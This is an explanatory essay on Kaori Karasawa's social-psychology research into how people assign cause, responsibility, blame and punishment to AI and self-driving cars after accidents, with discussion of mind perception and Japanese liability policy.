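# Kaori Karasawa on how people assign responsibility and blame to AI and robots

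## Karasawa's field, and why a perceived mind was expected to bring blame

Kaori Karasawa is a Japanese social psychologist who took a Ph.D. at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1992, joined the University of Tokyo in 2006 and was a professor there from 2010 until March 2026. In 2025 Karasawa began a two-year term as president of the Japanese Psychological Association and, in a greeting to members, *理事長挨拶* (2025), promised more exchange with other disciplines. According to the University of Tokyo's research profile, Karasawa studies how people infer others' intentions, motives and feelings, judge them based on those inferences, and then help, blame or forgive them. Karasawa has pursued this in work on prejudice against old and disabled people and, together with engineers and philosophers, has extended it to robots and AI. The Japanese grants database KAKEN records a project that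 Karasawa led from 2020 to 2024 on how perceiving a mind as able to feel affects moral judgment.

Psychologists developed their accounts of blame for human beings, and in those accounts blame depends on the mind that an observer sees in the wrongdoer. Applying them to machines is awkward because an AI system can act without a human operator and give a strong impression of thinking, yet law and custom make little provision for holding a machine responsible. Karasawa studied this problem with Tetsushi Tanibe, who completed a doctorate in social psychology at Tokyo in 2021. They used the case of a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian.

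### Cause, responsibility, blame and punishment

People ordinarily talk about cause, responsibility, blame and punishment without distinguishing them. Causal attribution is a judgment about who or what brought about an event. A roof tile that falls on a passer-by causes an injury, but nobody holds the tile responsible. Responsibility attribution is a judgment about who is answerable for the event, which in this case may be the owner of the house, who never touched the tile but knew it was loose. Blame is a reproach, usually with some anger in it. Punishment is a penalty that others impose on the wrongdoer, and people can blame a friend bitterly without wanting the friend punished.

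Researchers on machines and morals therefore tend to ask about these separately. Lee (2021), in a series of studies on robots that display emotions, treated blame and punishment as two signs of holding a robot morally responsible. Tanibe and Karasawa, in *Responsibility judgments toward traffic accidents by autonomous cars*, a conference paper of 2017, put separate questions about the cause of the accident, the responsibility for it and the penalties that should follow. (Even "responsibility" has more than one sense, since being at fault differs from having a duty to repair the damage. Their later work separates the two.)

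Tanibe points out in *人工知能による判断の自動化と道徳的問題*, a review article on automated judgment and morality, that several models of responsibility give an important place to intention. Suppose that one driver kills a pedestrian on purpose, another does so while looking at a phone, and a third does so because sound brakes failed without warning. To decide how harshly to judge each driver, an observer has to work out what the driver meant to do and could have foreseen, and those are facts about the driver's mind.

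If people judge this way, they would consider blaming a thing only if it seems to have a mind. Mind perception is a person's impression that something has mental capacities, whether or not it has them, and Tanibe and Karasawa say explicitly that their question concerns this impression. Researchers can therefore study whether people treat a car as if it could think without settling whether it can.

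### Two dimensions of perceived mind

Tanibe and Karasawa built on evidence from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), a one-page article in *Science*. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that people place things on a single scale, from less mind to more. The three Harvard psychologists tested this assumption with an online survey about thirteen characters. Seven were living human forms: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet.

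In each survey, respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on one question. They might judge whether the girl or the chimpanzee was more capable of feeling pain, on a five-point scale with "both equally" in the middle. Eighteen surveys dealt with mental capacities and six with personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. Gray and colleagues analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, most of them white, Christian and female.

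The *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* contains the description of Kismet that respondents read. It describes a "sociable" robot that picks up social signals and replies with its gaze, face, posture and "vocal babbles", so respondents were judging a robot with a face rather than an ordinary machine.

The researchers then used factor analysis, a technique that replaces many correlated measures with a few underlying ones, to find which capacities rose and fell together across the characters. They found two dimensions, which they named experience (the perceived capacity to feel) and agency (the perceived capacity to think, plan and control oneself). The table shows which capacities belonged to each dimension and how each dimension correlated with two of the personal judgments.

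| Dimension | Capacities, most typical first | Correlation with deserving punishment | Correlation with reluctance to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment, joy | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Agency | self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication, thought | 0.82 | 0.26 |

People rated adult humans high on both dimensions. They saw God as having much agency and little experience, and babies and animals as having more experience than agency. According to Tanibe's summary of the findings, they rated robots fairly high in agency and saw almost no experience in them. Theriault and Young (2014) illustrate the same contrast with specific capacities, saying that people may believe a robot has complex goals and still doubt that it can feel pain or fear.

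The punishment column is the most relevant to blame. The survey asked which of two characters would more deserve punishment "if both characters had caused a person's death". The answers correlated strongly with agency and hardly at all with experience, while reluctance to harm a character showed the reverse pattern. Gray and colleagues connected this with a distinction they trace to Aristotle, between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, to whom others can do right or wrong. They concluded that agency is linked to responsibility and experience to rights.

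A good deal of later work relies on this striking result, perhaps too heavily. The correlation of 0.82 is across thirteen characters, only one of which is a machine, so it could hold very well among people, animals and God even if the robot were far from the trend. The survey also asked only for comparisons, so a respondent who ranked Kismet above the frog as a candidate for punishment need not have thought that either deserved it.

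The two dimensions are also less distinct than their names suggest. Consciousness belongs almost equally to both, with a loading (roughly, its correlation with the dimension) of 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, and thought is split nearly as evenly. The first factor accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and the second for 8%, so the capacities mostly rose and fell together, much as the old single scale implied. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, called the two-part conclusion premature. Their four studies produced three groups of capacities, which they labelled body, heart and mind, and each group mixed some agency with some experience. If they are right, "perceived agency" is a less precise measure than it seems. The expectation that a perceived mind brings blame probably still holds, because it requires only that some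 set of perceived capacities, including planning and self-control, makes a thing look answerable.

### A robot that withheld twenty dollars

A correlation across babies, frogs and God is indirect evidence about machines. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, studied the matter directly by having a robot deprive people of money they had won. They write in the *Coding Manual for the Study* (2013), a technical report on their methods, that to their knowledge nobody had done this before.

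Forty undergraduates each spent about fifteen minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot from the Japanese research institute ATR. Robovie asked to shake hands, showed the student a bonsai tree and made small talk. A researcher in another room controlled its speech and movements, though it appeared to act on its own. Robovie then kept score in a scavenger hunt, in which a student who spotted seven items within two minutes would win $20. The researchers had made the game so easy that every student succeeded, but Robovie told each student that they had found only five. Most students argued with the robot, and some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

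In a 50-minute interview afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They judged it less accountable than a person who does the same thing, but more accountable than a vending machine that fails to give change. Ackerman, in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, reports that most believed Robovie could think and half called it conscious, while only about 30% believed it had emotions. As one would roughly expect from the 2007 survey, the students credited the robot with more thought than feeling and held it partly accountable.

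The 65% figure overstates how accountable people held the robot, though, because it includes everyone who assigned it any accountability at all. Tanibe reviews the experiment alongside research on an AI that made racially biased parole decisions, and notes that average ratings of the machine's responsibility stayed below the midpoint of the scale, so on average people leaned towards saying it was not responsible. The students had also just argued with a talking robot whose lines a human operator was sending, an experience that passengers in self-driving cars do not have. The comparison was with other possible culprits, each taken on its own, so it does not show how people divide responsibility between a robot and the humans who built or used it.

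That division matters in a traffic accident. Among their reasons for doing the research, Kahn and colleagues listed the example of a semi-autonomous car "with a personified interface" that malfunctions and causes a crash.

### What should follow for a self-driving car

The survey and the models of responsibility together lead to a prediction about AI. People hold a thing responsible to the extent that they see agency in it, and they are likely to see agency in an AI that does all the driving and decides for itself when to brake. The prediction is that when its driving kills someone, people will hold the AI responsible, and the more mind they see in it, the more responsible they will hold it. People also differ in anthropomorphism, the tendency to treat non-human things as if they had human-like minds. Those who do this most readily should also be the most ready to hold the AI responsible.

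That last step does not quite follow, because Gray and colleagues compared characters, using averages over many respondents, while the prediction compares respondents who are all looking at the same car. People on the whole might punish agents more than non-agents even if someone who sees a mind in every household object does not want to hold those objects to account.

A further prediction is that the more responsibility people assign to the AI, the less they should assign to its maker and user. If the car made the decision, then the company that built it and the user in the seat did not. Psychologists call this discounting. Once people have found one good explanation for an event, they give less weight to the others. In a survey, ratings of the AI's responsibility would correlate negatively with ratings of the maker's and the user's. If this is right, a manufacturer could reduce its own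 blame by making its product seem more like a person.

Unlike the first prediction, this one has to assume that responsibility for a single event is a fixed total, so that when one party bears more, another bears less. That is often false, since two people who plan a robbery together can each be fully responsible for it. Tanibe also raises the alternative possibility that if people don't accept that an artefact can be responsible, they will trace even the AI's own decisions back to humans.

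In the discussion of their 2017 paper, Tanibe and Karasawa present the two predictions as what should happen if autonomy and intention are the grounds of responsibility, without committing themselves to either. They describe their questions about maker and user as exploratory. From the start, they also had a sound doubt about the AI's own responsibility. When a person takes responsibility for a death, he or she may pay compensation, give up a licence or go to prison, and these count partly because they hurt. Nobody knows what an AI would suffer from, so it is unclear what would have to happen to an AI before anyone could say that it had taken responsibility.

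Most people see a robot as having some of the agency that makes a wrongdoer deserve punishment, but almost none of the experience needed to feel it. Respondents in 2007 could rank how much Kismet deserved punishment without saying what they would do to it. Someone who rates an AI's responsibility at four out of five may likewise have no idea what penalty the AI should face or how it could bear one. To address this, Tanibe and Karasawa also asked about particular penalties.

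## The 2017 studies: can a self-driving car's AI be responsible?

For their conference paper, Tanibe and Karasawa recruited 51 students and others on a university campus, 28 men and 23 women aged 18 to 52. Before reading about any car, the participants answered five questions on anthropomorphism, from a scale developed in research on Japanese memorial services for discarded possessions. One item was roughly "I sometimes think the things around me have human-like minds". They rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and their score was the average of the five answers.

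They then read a short story. Mr U, a company employee, commutes every day in a self-driving car whose AI does all the driving. One day a woman is crossing at a junction with poor visibility, and the car is slow to reduce its speed. It brakes hard by itself at almost the same moment Mr U notices her, but it cannot stop in time and kills her.

Participants used five-point scales to rate how far the AI, the manufacturer and the user were each a cause of the accident, and how far each was responsible for it. They also rated how strongly they agreed with four penalties. Everybody read the same story, so the researchers did not vary the AI's part in the crash. Instead, they relied on participants' disagreement about what had caused it.

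### Who held the AI responsible

Tanibe and Karasawa found that people who saw the AI as more of a cause also held it more responsible, but only if they were low in anthropomorphism. Among people high in the trait, the two ratings had no apparent connection. The expected pattern was the reverse, with people high in anthropomorphism being the ones to link cause to responsibility.

Ratings of the manufacturer followed the same pattern. Imagine two participants who would never suspect a kettle of having feelings. One thinks the AI had little to do with the death and the other thinks it was the main cause. The second will tend to give a higher responsibility rating to the AI, and a higher one to the company that built the car as well. Now imagine two participants who half believe that their kettle minds being left on. They may disagree just as much about the cause, but both will hold the company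 responsible at about 3 to 4 out of 5, including the one who thinks the AI was not the cause. (Statisticians call this an interaction, because the link between two measures depends on a third.)

Mr U's responsibility did not vary with the trait or the AI's causal role, so there was no sign that people excused him by holding the AI responsible. There was also no sign of discounting between the AI and the manufacturer, as their responsibility ratings had a weak positive correlation (r = 0.27, p = .065).

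### Four penalties

The penalties were a ban on using the car that had crashed, a halt to sales of the same model, compensation from the manufacturer and compensation from the user. Tanibe and Karasawa meant the ban as punishment for the AI. For each penalty, they calculated how well the three responsibility ratings and the anthropomorphism score predicted support for it. A coefficient of 0.5 in the table means that when a rating is one standard deviation higher, support for the penalty is half a standard deviation higher, with the other ratings held constant.

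| Predictor | Ban on the car that crashed | Halt to sales of the model | Manufacturer pays | User pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's responsibility | −0.047 | −0.073 | −0.006 | 0.041 |
| Manufacturer's responsibility | 0.370 | 0.509 | 0.582 | 0.109 |
| User's responsibility | 0.056 | −0.064 | −0.163 | 0.696 |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.242 | 0.159 | 0.069 | −0.138 |
| Share of variation explained | 21% | 28% | 35% | 55% |

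Only four of the coefficients were statistically significant: the manufacturer's first three and the user's last. Unsurprisingly, people who held the manufacturer responsible wanted it to stop selling the model and to pay, and people who held Mr U responsible wanted him to pay. The result for the ban is odd, because support for it rose with the responsibility people assigned to the manufacturer (0.370) but was unrelated to the responsibility they assigned to the AI (−0.047). The AI's responsibility predicted none of the four penalties.

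Tanibe and Karasawa conclude that participants asked about the AI's responsibility were really judging the manufacturer's. They argue this because the two ratings related to cause in the same way and correlated positively with each other, and because only the manufacturer's rating was related to the penalty meant for the AI. On this view, people do not intuitively accept that an artefact can be responsible, even when it drives itself.

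They suggest that people low in anthropomorphism treated the car as an ordinary industrial product and held the maker responsible for a fault in the AI as for any other defect. People high in the trait may have seen the AI as an actor whose behaviour its maker did not choose, and then blamed the maker for selling something it could not control. That would explain why the details of the crash mattered so little to this group.

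Tanibe and Karasawa expect more people to regard AI as autonomous as the technology improves, and the judgments of the high-anthropomorphism participants to become the majority view. They warn that a manufacturer would then gain little by arguing that the AI had acted on its own. The public might try to hold the company responsible even when the AI was not the cause, or when the cause was unknown. Tanibe and Karasawa do not want the law to go that far, but they think society will accept rules only if those rules take such intuitions into account.

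The warning is plausible, but it goes well beyond the evidence. The researchers did not ask participants whether the maker had sold an uncontrollable product, and they offer that explanation only as a possibility. The forecast also assumes that people who come to see AI as autonomous through experience will make the same judgments as people who now see minds in their belongings. But people can learn that a car makes its own decisions without starting to see minds in their other possessions.

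### How far the inference holds

The study is stronger evidence against discounting than for the claim that participants took "the AI's responsibility" to mean the maker's. If two questions measure the same judgment, the answers should correlate strongly, but these ratings correlated at 0.27, which means they share only about 7% of their variation. With 51 participants, the true correlation could reasonably be anywhere from about zero to about 0.5. That range makes the negative correlation implied by discounting unlikely, but it also fits badly with the idea that participants were answering one question twice. A positive correlation this weak could arise just because some people give everyone high ratings. Participants may also have called the AI responsible in the loose sense that bad brakes are responsible for a crash, though the Japanese word *sekinin* probably fits that sense less well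 than the English word does.

The small sample especially weakens the evidence for the interaction, because estimating how a link differs between kinds of people takes far more data than estimating the link itself. A handful of unusual respondents could have produced the flat line among people high in anthropomorphism. The small sample also makes the penalty results less certain. The margin of error on each coefficient for the ban is roughly a quarter of a point either way, so a modest link between the AI's responsibility and the ban could have gone undetected.

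Tanibe and Karasawa acknowledge three limits of their study. Reactions to an invented case may differ from reactions to a real death. Participants may have read the ban on the car as a penalty on its maker, much like the halt to sales. And a general tendency to see minds in objects is only a stand-in for how much of a mind people saw in this particular AI. The researchers do not list the sample size or the weak correlation as limits, though they call the correlation weak when they report it and count it among the grounds for their conclusion.

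### What would count as punishing an AI

The concession about the ban weakens the most striking number in the paper. If participants did not see the ban as punishing the AI, its lack of any relation to the AI's responsibility is not evidence about whether they would punish an AI. Someone might also support taking a dangerous car off the road as a precaution, without wanting to punish anybody. That may be why the ratings explained support for the ban less well than support for any other penalty. There is weak evidence of a wish to punish the car itself, since people high in anthropomorphism were somewhat more in favour of the ban (0.242), but this result was not statistically significant. Tanibe and Karasawa say researchers need to study a wider range of treatments, such as physically destroying the machine, to find out whether punishing an artefact is possible at all.

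The question was still largely open eight years later, when Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) reviewed research on the public's wish to punish AI in *Till I can get my satisfaction* and found very little. They point out that in an earlier study of a self-driving car accident, Waytz and colleagues asked whether the engineer should be "punished", the company "punished financially" and the car "destroyed", as if destroying a machine were the natural equivalent of punishing it. It is uncertain whether the public agrees, and even harder to say what the equivalent would be for software that exists in many copies. Legal scholars have proposed deletion as a death penalty and work for the public good as community service, but people may not see deletion as a harm.

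People do sometimes try to punish machines, whatever they believe about them. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which participants discovered that a computer had cheated them when dividing some money. The participants gave up part of their own share so the computer would get less, and only later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

People also say they want to punish machines when researchers ask them directly. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, gave 3,315 US residents a case from medicine or war in which an AI program, a robot or a human did harm. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Yet participants saw hardly any awareness in the machines (0.54). On balance, they also doubted that punishment would deter a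 machine or give it what it deserved, and they opposed letting machines own the assets they would need to pay a fine. They thought punishment might serve only one purpose, reform, since a machine could learn from its mistakes.

These answers are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the 2017 result, in which "the AI's responsibility" is only another name for the maker's. On that reading, people should have little wish to punish the AI itself, but Lima and colleagues found a moderate wish to do so. The difference may come from the questions asked, because it is easier to say that an AI deserves punishment than to name a penalty that would actually punish it. Tanibe and Karasawa were right to ask about a concrete penalty, but a ban on using the car was a poor choice.

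### The mind people see in a particular machine

The concession about the trait matters as much, because someone may attribute feelings to a childhood doll but not to a car, or think a self-driving car makes shrewd decisions while seeing no mind in a doll. The puzzling result for people high in anthropomorphism might therefore be weak evidence about perceived agency, especially as the sample item is about human-like minds in general. In *The attribution of responsibility to the manufacturer and/or user after an accident*, Tanibe and Karasawa (2021) turned to the mental capacities that people see in autonomous machines.

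Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) used a more direct measure in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. They had 975 US residents rate a selection of 26 entities, including a Tesla with Full Self-Driving, on scales from 0 to 100. They measured moral agency by averaging ratings of how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. The Tesla scored 54.58, the highest of the fourteen AIs and about level with a chimpanzee, but well below a corporation.

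AIs that were seen as having more agency also tended to be seen as having more moral agency, as expected from the theory, but the link was weaker than for people, animals and other things. Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, scored highest on agency but fairly low on moral agency. Something besides perceived mind seems to have raised the car's score, perhaps the fact that a car can kill. The description also named Tesla as the designer, so some respondents who held the car responsible may have been thinking of the company.

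Even a direct measure shows only what people perceive at one moment. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) asked 129 people to imagine that a relative's humanlike housework robot, HK-12, had broken down and was moving its arms aimlessly. Some read that they repaired it with a screwdriver, others that they moved it to the next room, and the rest that the relative did one or the other. People who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves thought it more capable of feeling pleasure than did those who imagined moving it. When the relative did the work, it made no difference whether the robot was repaired or moved.

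Tanibe and colleagues explain this by proposing that people expect a good or bad deed to affect someone who can feel it, so after imagining that they helped the robot, they attribute feelings to it. The effect was clear for pleasure but fell short of significance on the broader scale of experience (p = .087), and the experiment did not test whether helping raised perceived agency, the dimension associated with punishment. The finding still matters for blame because it suggests that the amount of mind people see in a machine can change with their interactions with it. An owner who has looked after a car for years may see more mind in it than a student who reads a paragraph about Mr U's car, and the crash itself may change how much either of them sees.

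Later evidence suggests that such shifts are small, at least when people only read about a machine. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, with 429 and 677 people, who read about a man either maintaining a robot or stabbing its sensors with a scalpel. Readers thought the robot could feel slightly more pain when it was stabbed, though most still doubted that it could feel any. The stabbing did not change how much mind they attributed to the robot overall.

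## The 2021 study and its use for rules on AI: who must put the harm right?

The Japanese word for responsibility, like the English one, can mean being at fault for an event or having a duty to deal with the harm it causes. The two usually go together. A tenant who leaves a tap running and floods the flat below is at fault and also has to pay. But when a pipe bursts inside the wall, the landlord must send a plumber and repair the ceiling, even if nobody could have known that the pipe was weak. In 2017, participants gave each party a single rating for responsibility and could have had either sense in mind. For their 2021 study, Tanibe and Karasawa separated fault, which they called problem responsibility (*mondai sekinin*), from the duty to deal with the harm, which they called solution responsibility (*kaiketsu sekinin*).

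The story was again about a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian. Participants judged how far the AI, the manufacturer and the user had caused the death, and how much of each kind of responsibility the manufacturer and the user bore. Tanibe and Karasawa also measured how far participants credited autonomous machines with mental capacities such as intention. This measure comes much closer to perceived agency than the 2017 scale did.

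### Causes that rise together

Participants who saw the AI as a cause of the death also tended to see the manufacturer and the user as causes, the opposite of what discounting implies. In the 2022 review, Tanibe concludes that people traced the AI's behaviour back to those who had developed or used it, rather than giving one cause less weight because of another.

This is less surprising than it may look. Discounting works when explanations compete, as when either frost or a stone could have cracked a window. A dog that bites a visitor does not compete with the owner who left the gate open, because the bite needed both of them. If participants thought of the AI as one link in a chain that began at the factory, calling it a cause would not have excused the factory. (As in 2017, the pattern could also arise because some people give everyone high ratings, but a strong tendency to excuse the humans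 would probably have shown up anyway.)

The result for intention is harder to reconcile with the theory. Participants who credited autonomous machines with capacities such as intention saw the manufacturer as more of a cause, although the theory predicts they would be the most likely to say the car caused the harm. Tanibe and Karasawa conclude that people do not see an AI as acting independently of humans, even when they think it is autonomous. Tanibe draws a similar conclusion about responsibility in a doctoral thesis, *人工知能に対する認知とその社会的影響*, which found that people still held the maker and the user responsible for what an autonomous AI did.

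It is unclear why people who credit machines with intention also tend to see the manufacturer as a cause. Perhaps they assume that a machine with intentions got them from its designers. Or they may think such a machine is so capable that an accident must be a sign of bad workmanship. A company could answer a suspicion of bad workmanship with evidence about its testing, but that evidence would not rebut the idea that the company gave the car its intentions.

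### Not at fault, yet obliged to act

Tanibe and Karasawa then used path analysis, a technique that estimates several links at once, to test whether seeing the AI as a cause was linked directly to holding the manufacturer responsible, or only through seeing the manufacturer as a cause too. People who saw the AI as a cause saw the manufacturer as more of a cause, and so held the manufacturer more at fault. With the manufacturer's causal rating held constant, the AI's causal rating was not reliably linked to how much people faulted the manufacturer, but it was still linked to how much they thought the manufacturer had a duty to deal with the harm.

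Suppose a car's AI mistakes a woman carrying a large mirror for a stretch of empty road and hits her, killing her. The manufacturer tested the system properly, and no engineer could have foreseen the error. Two people read about the accident, and both rate the manufacturer's part in causing it at 2 out of 5. One also gives the AI a 2, because he thinks the woman stepped out too suddenly for any driver to avoid her. The other gives the AI a 5, because she thinks its mistake caused the death. If they resemble Tanibe and Karasawa's participants, they will assign the manufacturer about the same small amount of fault. But the one who gave the AI a 5 will be more inclined to say that the company must deal with the consequences, perhaps by compensating the family, finding out what went wrong and correcting the software in every car it has sold.

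Accidents of this kind are plausible. Tanibe points out that AI built on deep learning makes probabilistic judgments, so it will sometimes be wrong even if its developers made no mistake.

Participants who saw the AI as a cause of the accident generally saw the manufacturer as a cause too, and therefore as more at fault. The analysis isolates an additional duty, beyond what the manufacturer's own part in the accident would explain. Tanibe and Karasawa's summary, that people expected the manufacturer to solve a problem for which it was not to blame, is too strong if taken literally.

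The additional duty is also open to doubt. The AI's causal rating had a significant direct link with only one of the two kinds of responsibility, but the two links may differ little in size, and researchers would have to compare them directly to establish a difference. The direction of influence is uncertain too, because researchers draw the arrows in a path diagram from theory, not from the data. Someone who wants a wealthy company to pay may therefore look for a fault in its software, and the ratings would look much the same. An experiment could test the direction by telling some readers that the AI misjudged the road and others that a tyre burst. Ratings of an invented case can show which judgments go together, and the firmest result here is that readers who blamed the AI's driving were no more likely to excuse the humans.

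### Who is able to repair the harm

People may place the extra duty on the manufacturer because nobody else can carry it out. A passenger cannot rewrite the software, and the AI cannot compensate a family. An analysis that fits this idea appears in the final report of a separate research project on responsibility and autonomous machines, led by Kazuya Matsuura of Toyo University. Matsuura and colleagues treat responsibility as a relation with four parts, in which someone owes something to someone for something. A company, for instance, owes compensation to victims for its pollution. The relation fails if the party who owes cannot deliver, so a doctor who makes a fatal mistake cannot have a responsibility to bring the patient back to life. Matsuura and colleagues leave open whether an autonomous machine could ever be the party that owes.

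The philosopher Hideaki Sato comes closer to an answer in a research report for fiscal 2021, arguing that a self-driving car regarded as a moral agent could be culpable, but that nobody could make it bear the burden that normally follows. Someone who thinks the AI killed the woman with the mirror but cannot owe her family anything has to find another party that owes them something.

Tanibe and Karasawa did not test this explanation. Tanibe's diagram of their results contains responsibility ratings for the manufacturer and the user but none for the AI. Tanibe relies on two other studies for the AI's responsibility, the Robovie experiment and one by Shank, DeSanti and Maninger (2019) on wrongdoing by AI and human decision-makers. Average ratings in both stayed below the midpoint. The thesis goes a little further and concludes that people never regarded the AI as a bearer of moral responsibility,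 however autonomous it was. But an average below the midpoint is not zero, and it could include a sizeable minority who hold the AI responsible.

Karasawa led a grant project from 2020 to 2024 that produced evidence about what people think AI lacks. In the first-year report, Karasawa describes a study in which respondents rated successful people, rich people, elderly people, poor people and AI on a new scale with two dimensions, a "feeling mind" and a "doing mind". They rated AI low on the feeling mind, but they rated poor and elderly people below AI on the doing mind. In a later report, Karasawa again found that people attribute little capacity for experience to AI, and concluded that researchers must first establish the conditions under which people anthropomorphise it.

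The ratings of poor and elderly people reflect badly on the respondents and pose a problem for the theory. The doing mind is roughly what Gray and colleagues called agency. If perceived agency determined whom people hold responsible, they would hold an AI more responsible for a death than they would an elderly driver, and probably few people would. An elderly driver can feel remorse and suffer in prison. The capacity to feel may therefore matter more to responsibility than the 2007 survey suggested, at least when people think about what should happen after the accident.

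### From lay judgment to rules

As in 2017, Tanibe and Karasawa offer their findings as a reason to examine public attitudes when making rules about AI. In a review, Tanibe adds that anyone debating responsibility for an AI's decisions should say what they mean by "responsibility", or the debate will become confused.

Japanese law already separates fault from the duty to pay. The lawyer Yuka Nakagawa explains in *自動運転をめぐる法的責任* that a driver is criminally liable for an injury only if at fault, but civil liability for traffic injuries comes close to liability without fault. Civil liability falls on the person who operates the vehicle and is backed by compulsory insurance and state compensation. In 2018 a transport ministry panel proposed keeping this arrangement for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. The Jakarta Post (2018) reported in *Car owners to be responsible for self-driving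 accidents* that the panel gave priority to compensating victims, since many analysts thought it would be difficult to prove that a vehicle was defective. Owners would pay for the insurance, and an insurer could later seek compensation from the manufacturer if it was responsible.

Under this proposal the first duty to pay falls on the owner's side, whereas participants who saw the AI as a cause looked to the manufacturer. Tanibe and Karasawa's argument is about this kind of mismatch. A bereaved family that receives money from an owner's insurer may well feel that the manufacturer has escaped responsibility, especially if the insurer settles with the manufacturer later in private. Solution responsibility also covers more than compensation. It includes preventing other cars from making the same mistake, which an insurer cannot do.

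Officials and manufacturers have since taken up both points. In December 2023, Japan's Digital Agency set out the aims of a new working group in *第1回事務局資料* (2023): full relief for victims and responsible deployment of the technology. The group was to consider who might bear what kind of responsibility after an accident and how they should discharge it. Two months later, in a presentation on liability for accidents involving automated vehicles, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association told the group that accidents can happen without any defect or negligence, and that rules are needed to make clear who is responsible for them. The case of the woman with the mirror is one example. The 2021 findings suggest that many people would be dissatisfied with a rule that left the manufacturer with no further duties because it had done nothing wrong.

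Matsuura's project gives some support to this from outside the questionnaire. In fiscal 2018 its members staged a mock trial for the public, using a video of an imagined self-driving car accident. A lawyer explained the current law and its limits, and the members then surveyed the audience. Respondents mostly held the manufacturer or the occupant responsible and seldom the machine, although the machine had been driving. Matsuura and colleagues saw a large gap between this and legal discussion of giving rights and responsibilities to machines. They report only a tendency, without percentages, and people who attend a mock trial about self-driving cars are hardly typical of the public. The lawyer's explanation may also have influenced the audience, since nobody can sue a car under current law.

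In discussions the following year, the project's members also noticed that citizens talked about the victim's pain and compensation for individuals, while legal experts asked how the law should classify the event and what would keep society functioning. A survey limited to the question of who is responsible would miss this disagreement, because both groups might name the manufacturer for different reasons.

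### When the public may be wrong

Public opinion does not settle what the law should be, and there is good evidence that people's judgments about self-driving cars can be unfair. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments with 2,668 people on whether passengers are responsible when a car injures a pedestrian. They compared the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi, none of whom had direct control over the vehicle. Legal and ethical analysts usually hold that people should not answer for harm beyond their control, but participants held the users of driverless cars more responsible than the passenger in the ordinary taxi. They did so in both China and South Korea, and whether or not the user was in the car. A belief that these users had more control did not explain the difference. A law based on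 this intuition would make people pay for harm they could not have prevented.

Another example comes from an experiment in Tanibe's thesis, which described a bank whose loan screening disadvantaged women and varied whether an AI or a human made the decisions. Participants judged the same inequality less unfair when the AI did the screening. Tanibe warns in the review that unfair conditions may persist if people are slow to see an AI's biased decisions as a moral problem. This risk is a reason to make anti-discrimination rules stricter than public opinion.

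Lay people's judgments may also depend on how the question is put. In a master's thesis, Shiraishi (2026) asked Japanese-language and English-language respondents to choose the party most responsible for a self-driving car accident. When they imagined themselves as the user, the Japanese group chose the user and the manufacturer about equally often, while more than half of the English group chose the manufacturer. When the user was someone else, both groups chose the manufacturer most often. Each group had only about a hundred people, so these results are only suggestive. The regression results printed for the two languages are identical, so the thesis's finer analyses are not reliable. Still, a lawmaker who wanted to follow public opinion would have to choose between these answers.

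Tanibe accepts in the review that such studies can show how people judge, but not what laws or moral norms about AI ought to be. The review claims only that knowing how people judge helps in building a system they will accept, and that psychology can supply a foundation for the debate.

This modest reply is right within limits, but it assumes that people resist rules that conflict with their intuitions about a case, which neither the 2017 survey nor the 2021 study tested. Tanibe and Karasawa measured judgments of an accident but did not ask whether participants would support a compensation scheme. People live with many laws they would not have written, and Japanese car owners already live with liability that hardly depends on fault. Lawmakers can probably learn more from lay judgments about what they will have to explain than about what to enact. If the owner's insurer pays first, for example,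 the government would do well to make the later claim against the manufacturer visible.

### Karasawa's part in policy

Karasawa has also worked on these questions in Japanese science policy. According to the University of Tokyo's profile, Karasawa became director of RInCA in April 2020. RInCA is a Japan Science and Technology Agency programme that funds research on the ethical, legal and social issues of new technology. One of its projects, described in Nakano (2022), *ELSI を踏まえた自動運転技術の現場に即した社会実装手法の構築*, aims to establish a way to resolve disputes over automated-driving accidents using objective evidence. Karasawa also joined the Science Council of Japan's committee on automated driving and next-generation mobility in 2020, and spoke about RInCA at the council's public forum on automated driving in December 2021.

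Karasawa's own writing on the subject is more about acceptance than blame. In slides for the Science Council, *自動運転に対する受容的態度とは*, Karasawa argues that researchers must ask what understanding and evaluations people's approval of automated driving rests on, as well as what percentage approve. A 2021 article in the journal of Japan's Society of Automotive Engineers has the same main title. The slides report a survey in which people saw both greater risks and greater benefits in fully automated cars than in cars that sometimes need a driver. In Shiraishi's summary of what appears to be the same survey, people who expected social benefits such as fewer traffic jams and accidents found the cars more useful, and those who found them useful were more willing to use them. Feeling threatened by the cars did not affect how willing people were to use them.

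Based on the survey, Karasawa recommends that those who promote automated driving communicate its risks accurately before seeking agreement about its benefits. Karasawa also recommends that they be accountable for what they do and follow fair procedures, and that the people affected think the information through for themselves. Karasawa wants the debate to begin with the transport system as a whole, since moving about is a basic human need and attitudes to automated cars depend on the role the cars would play in meeting it.

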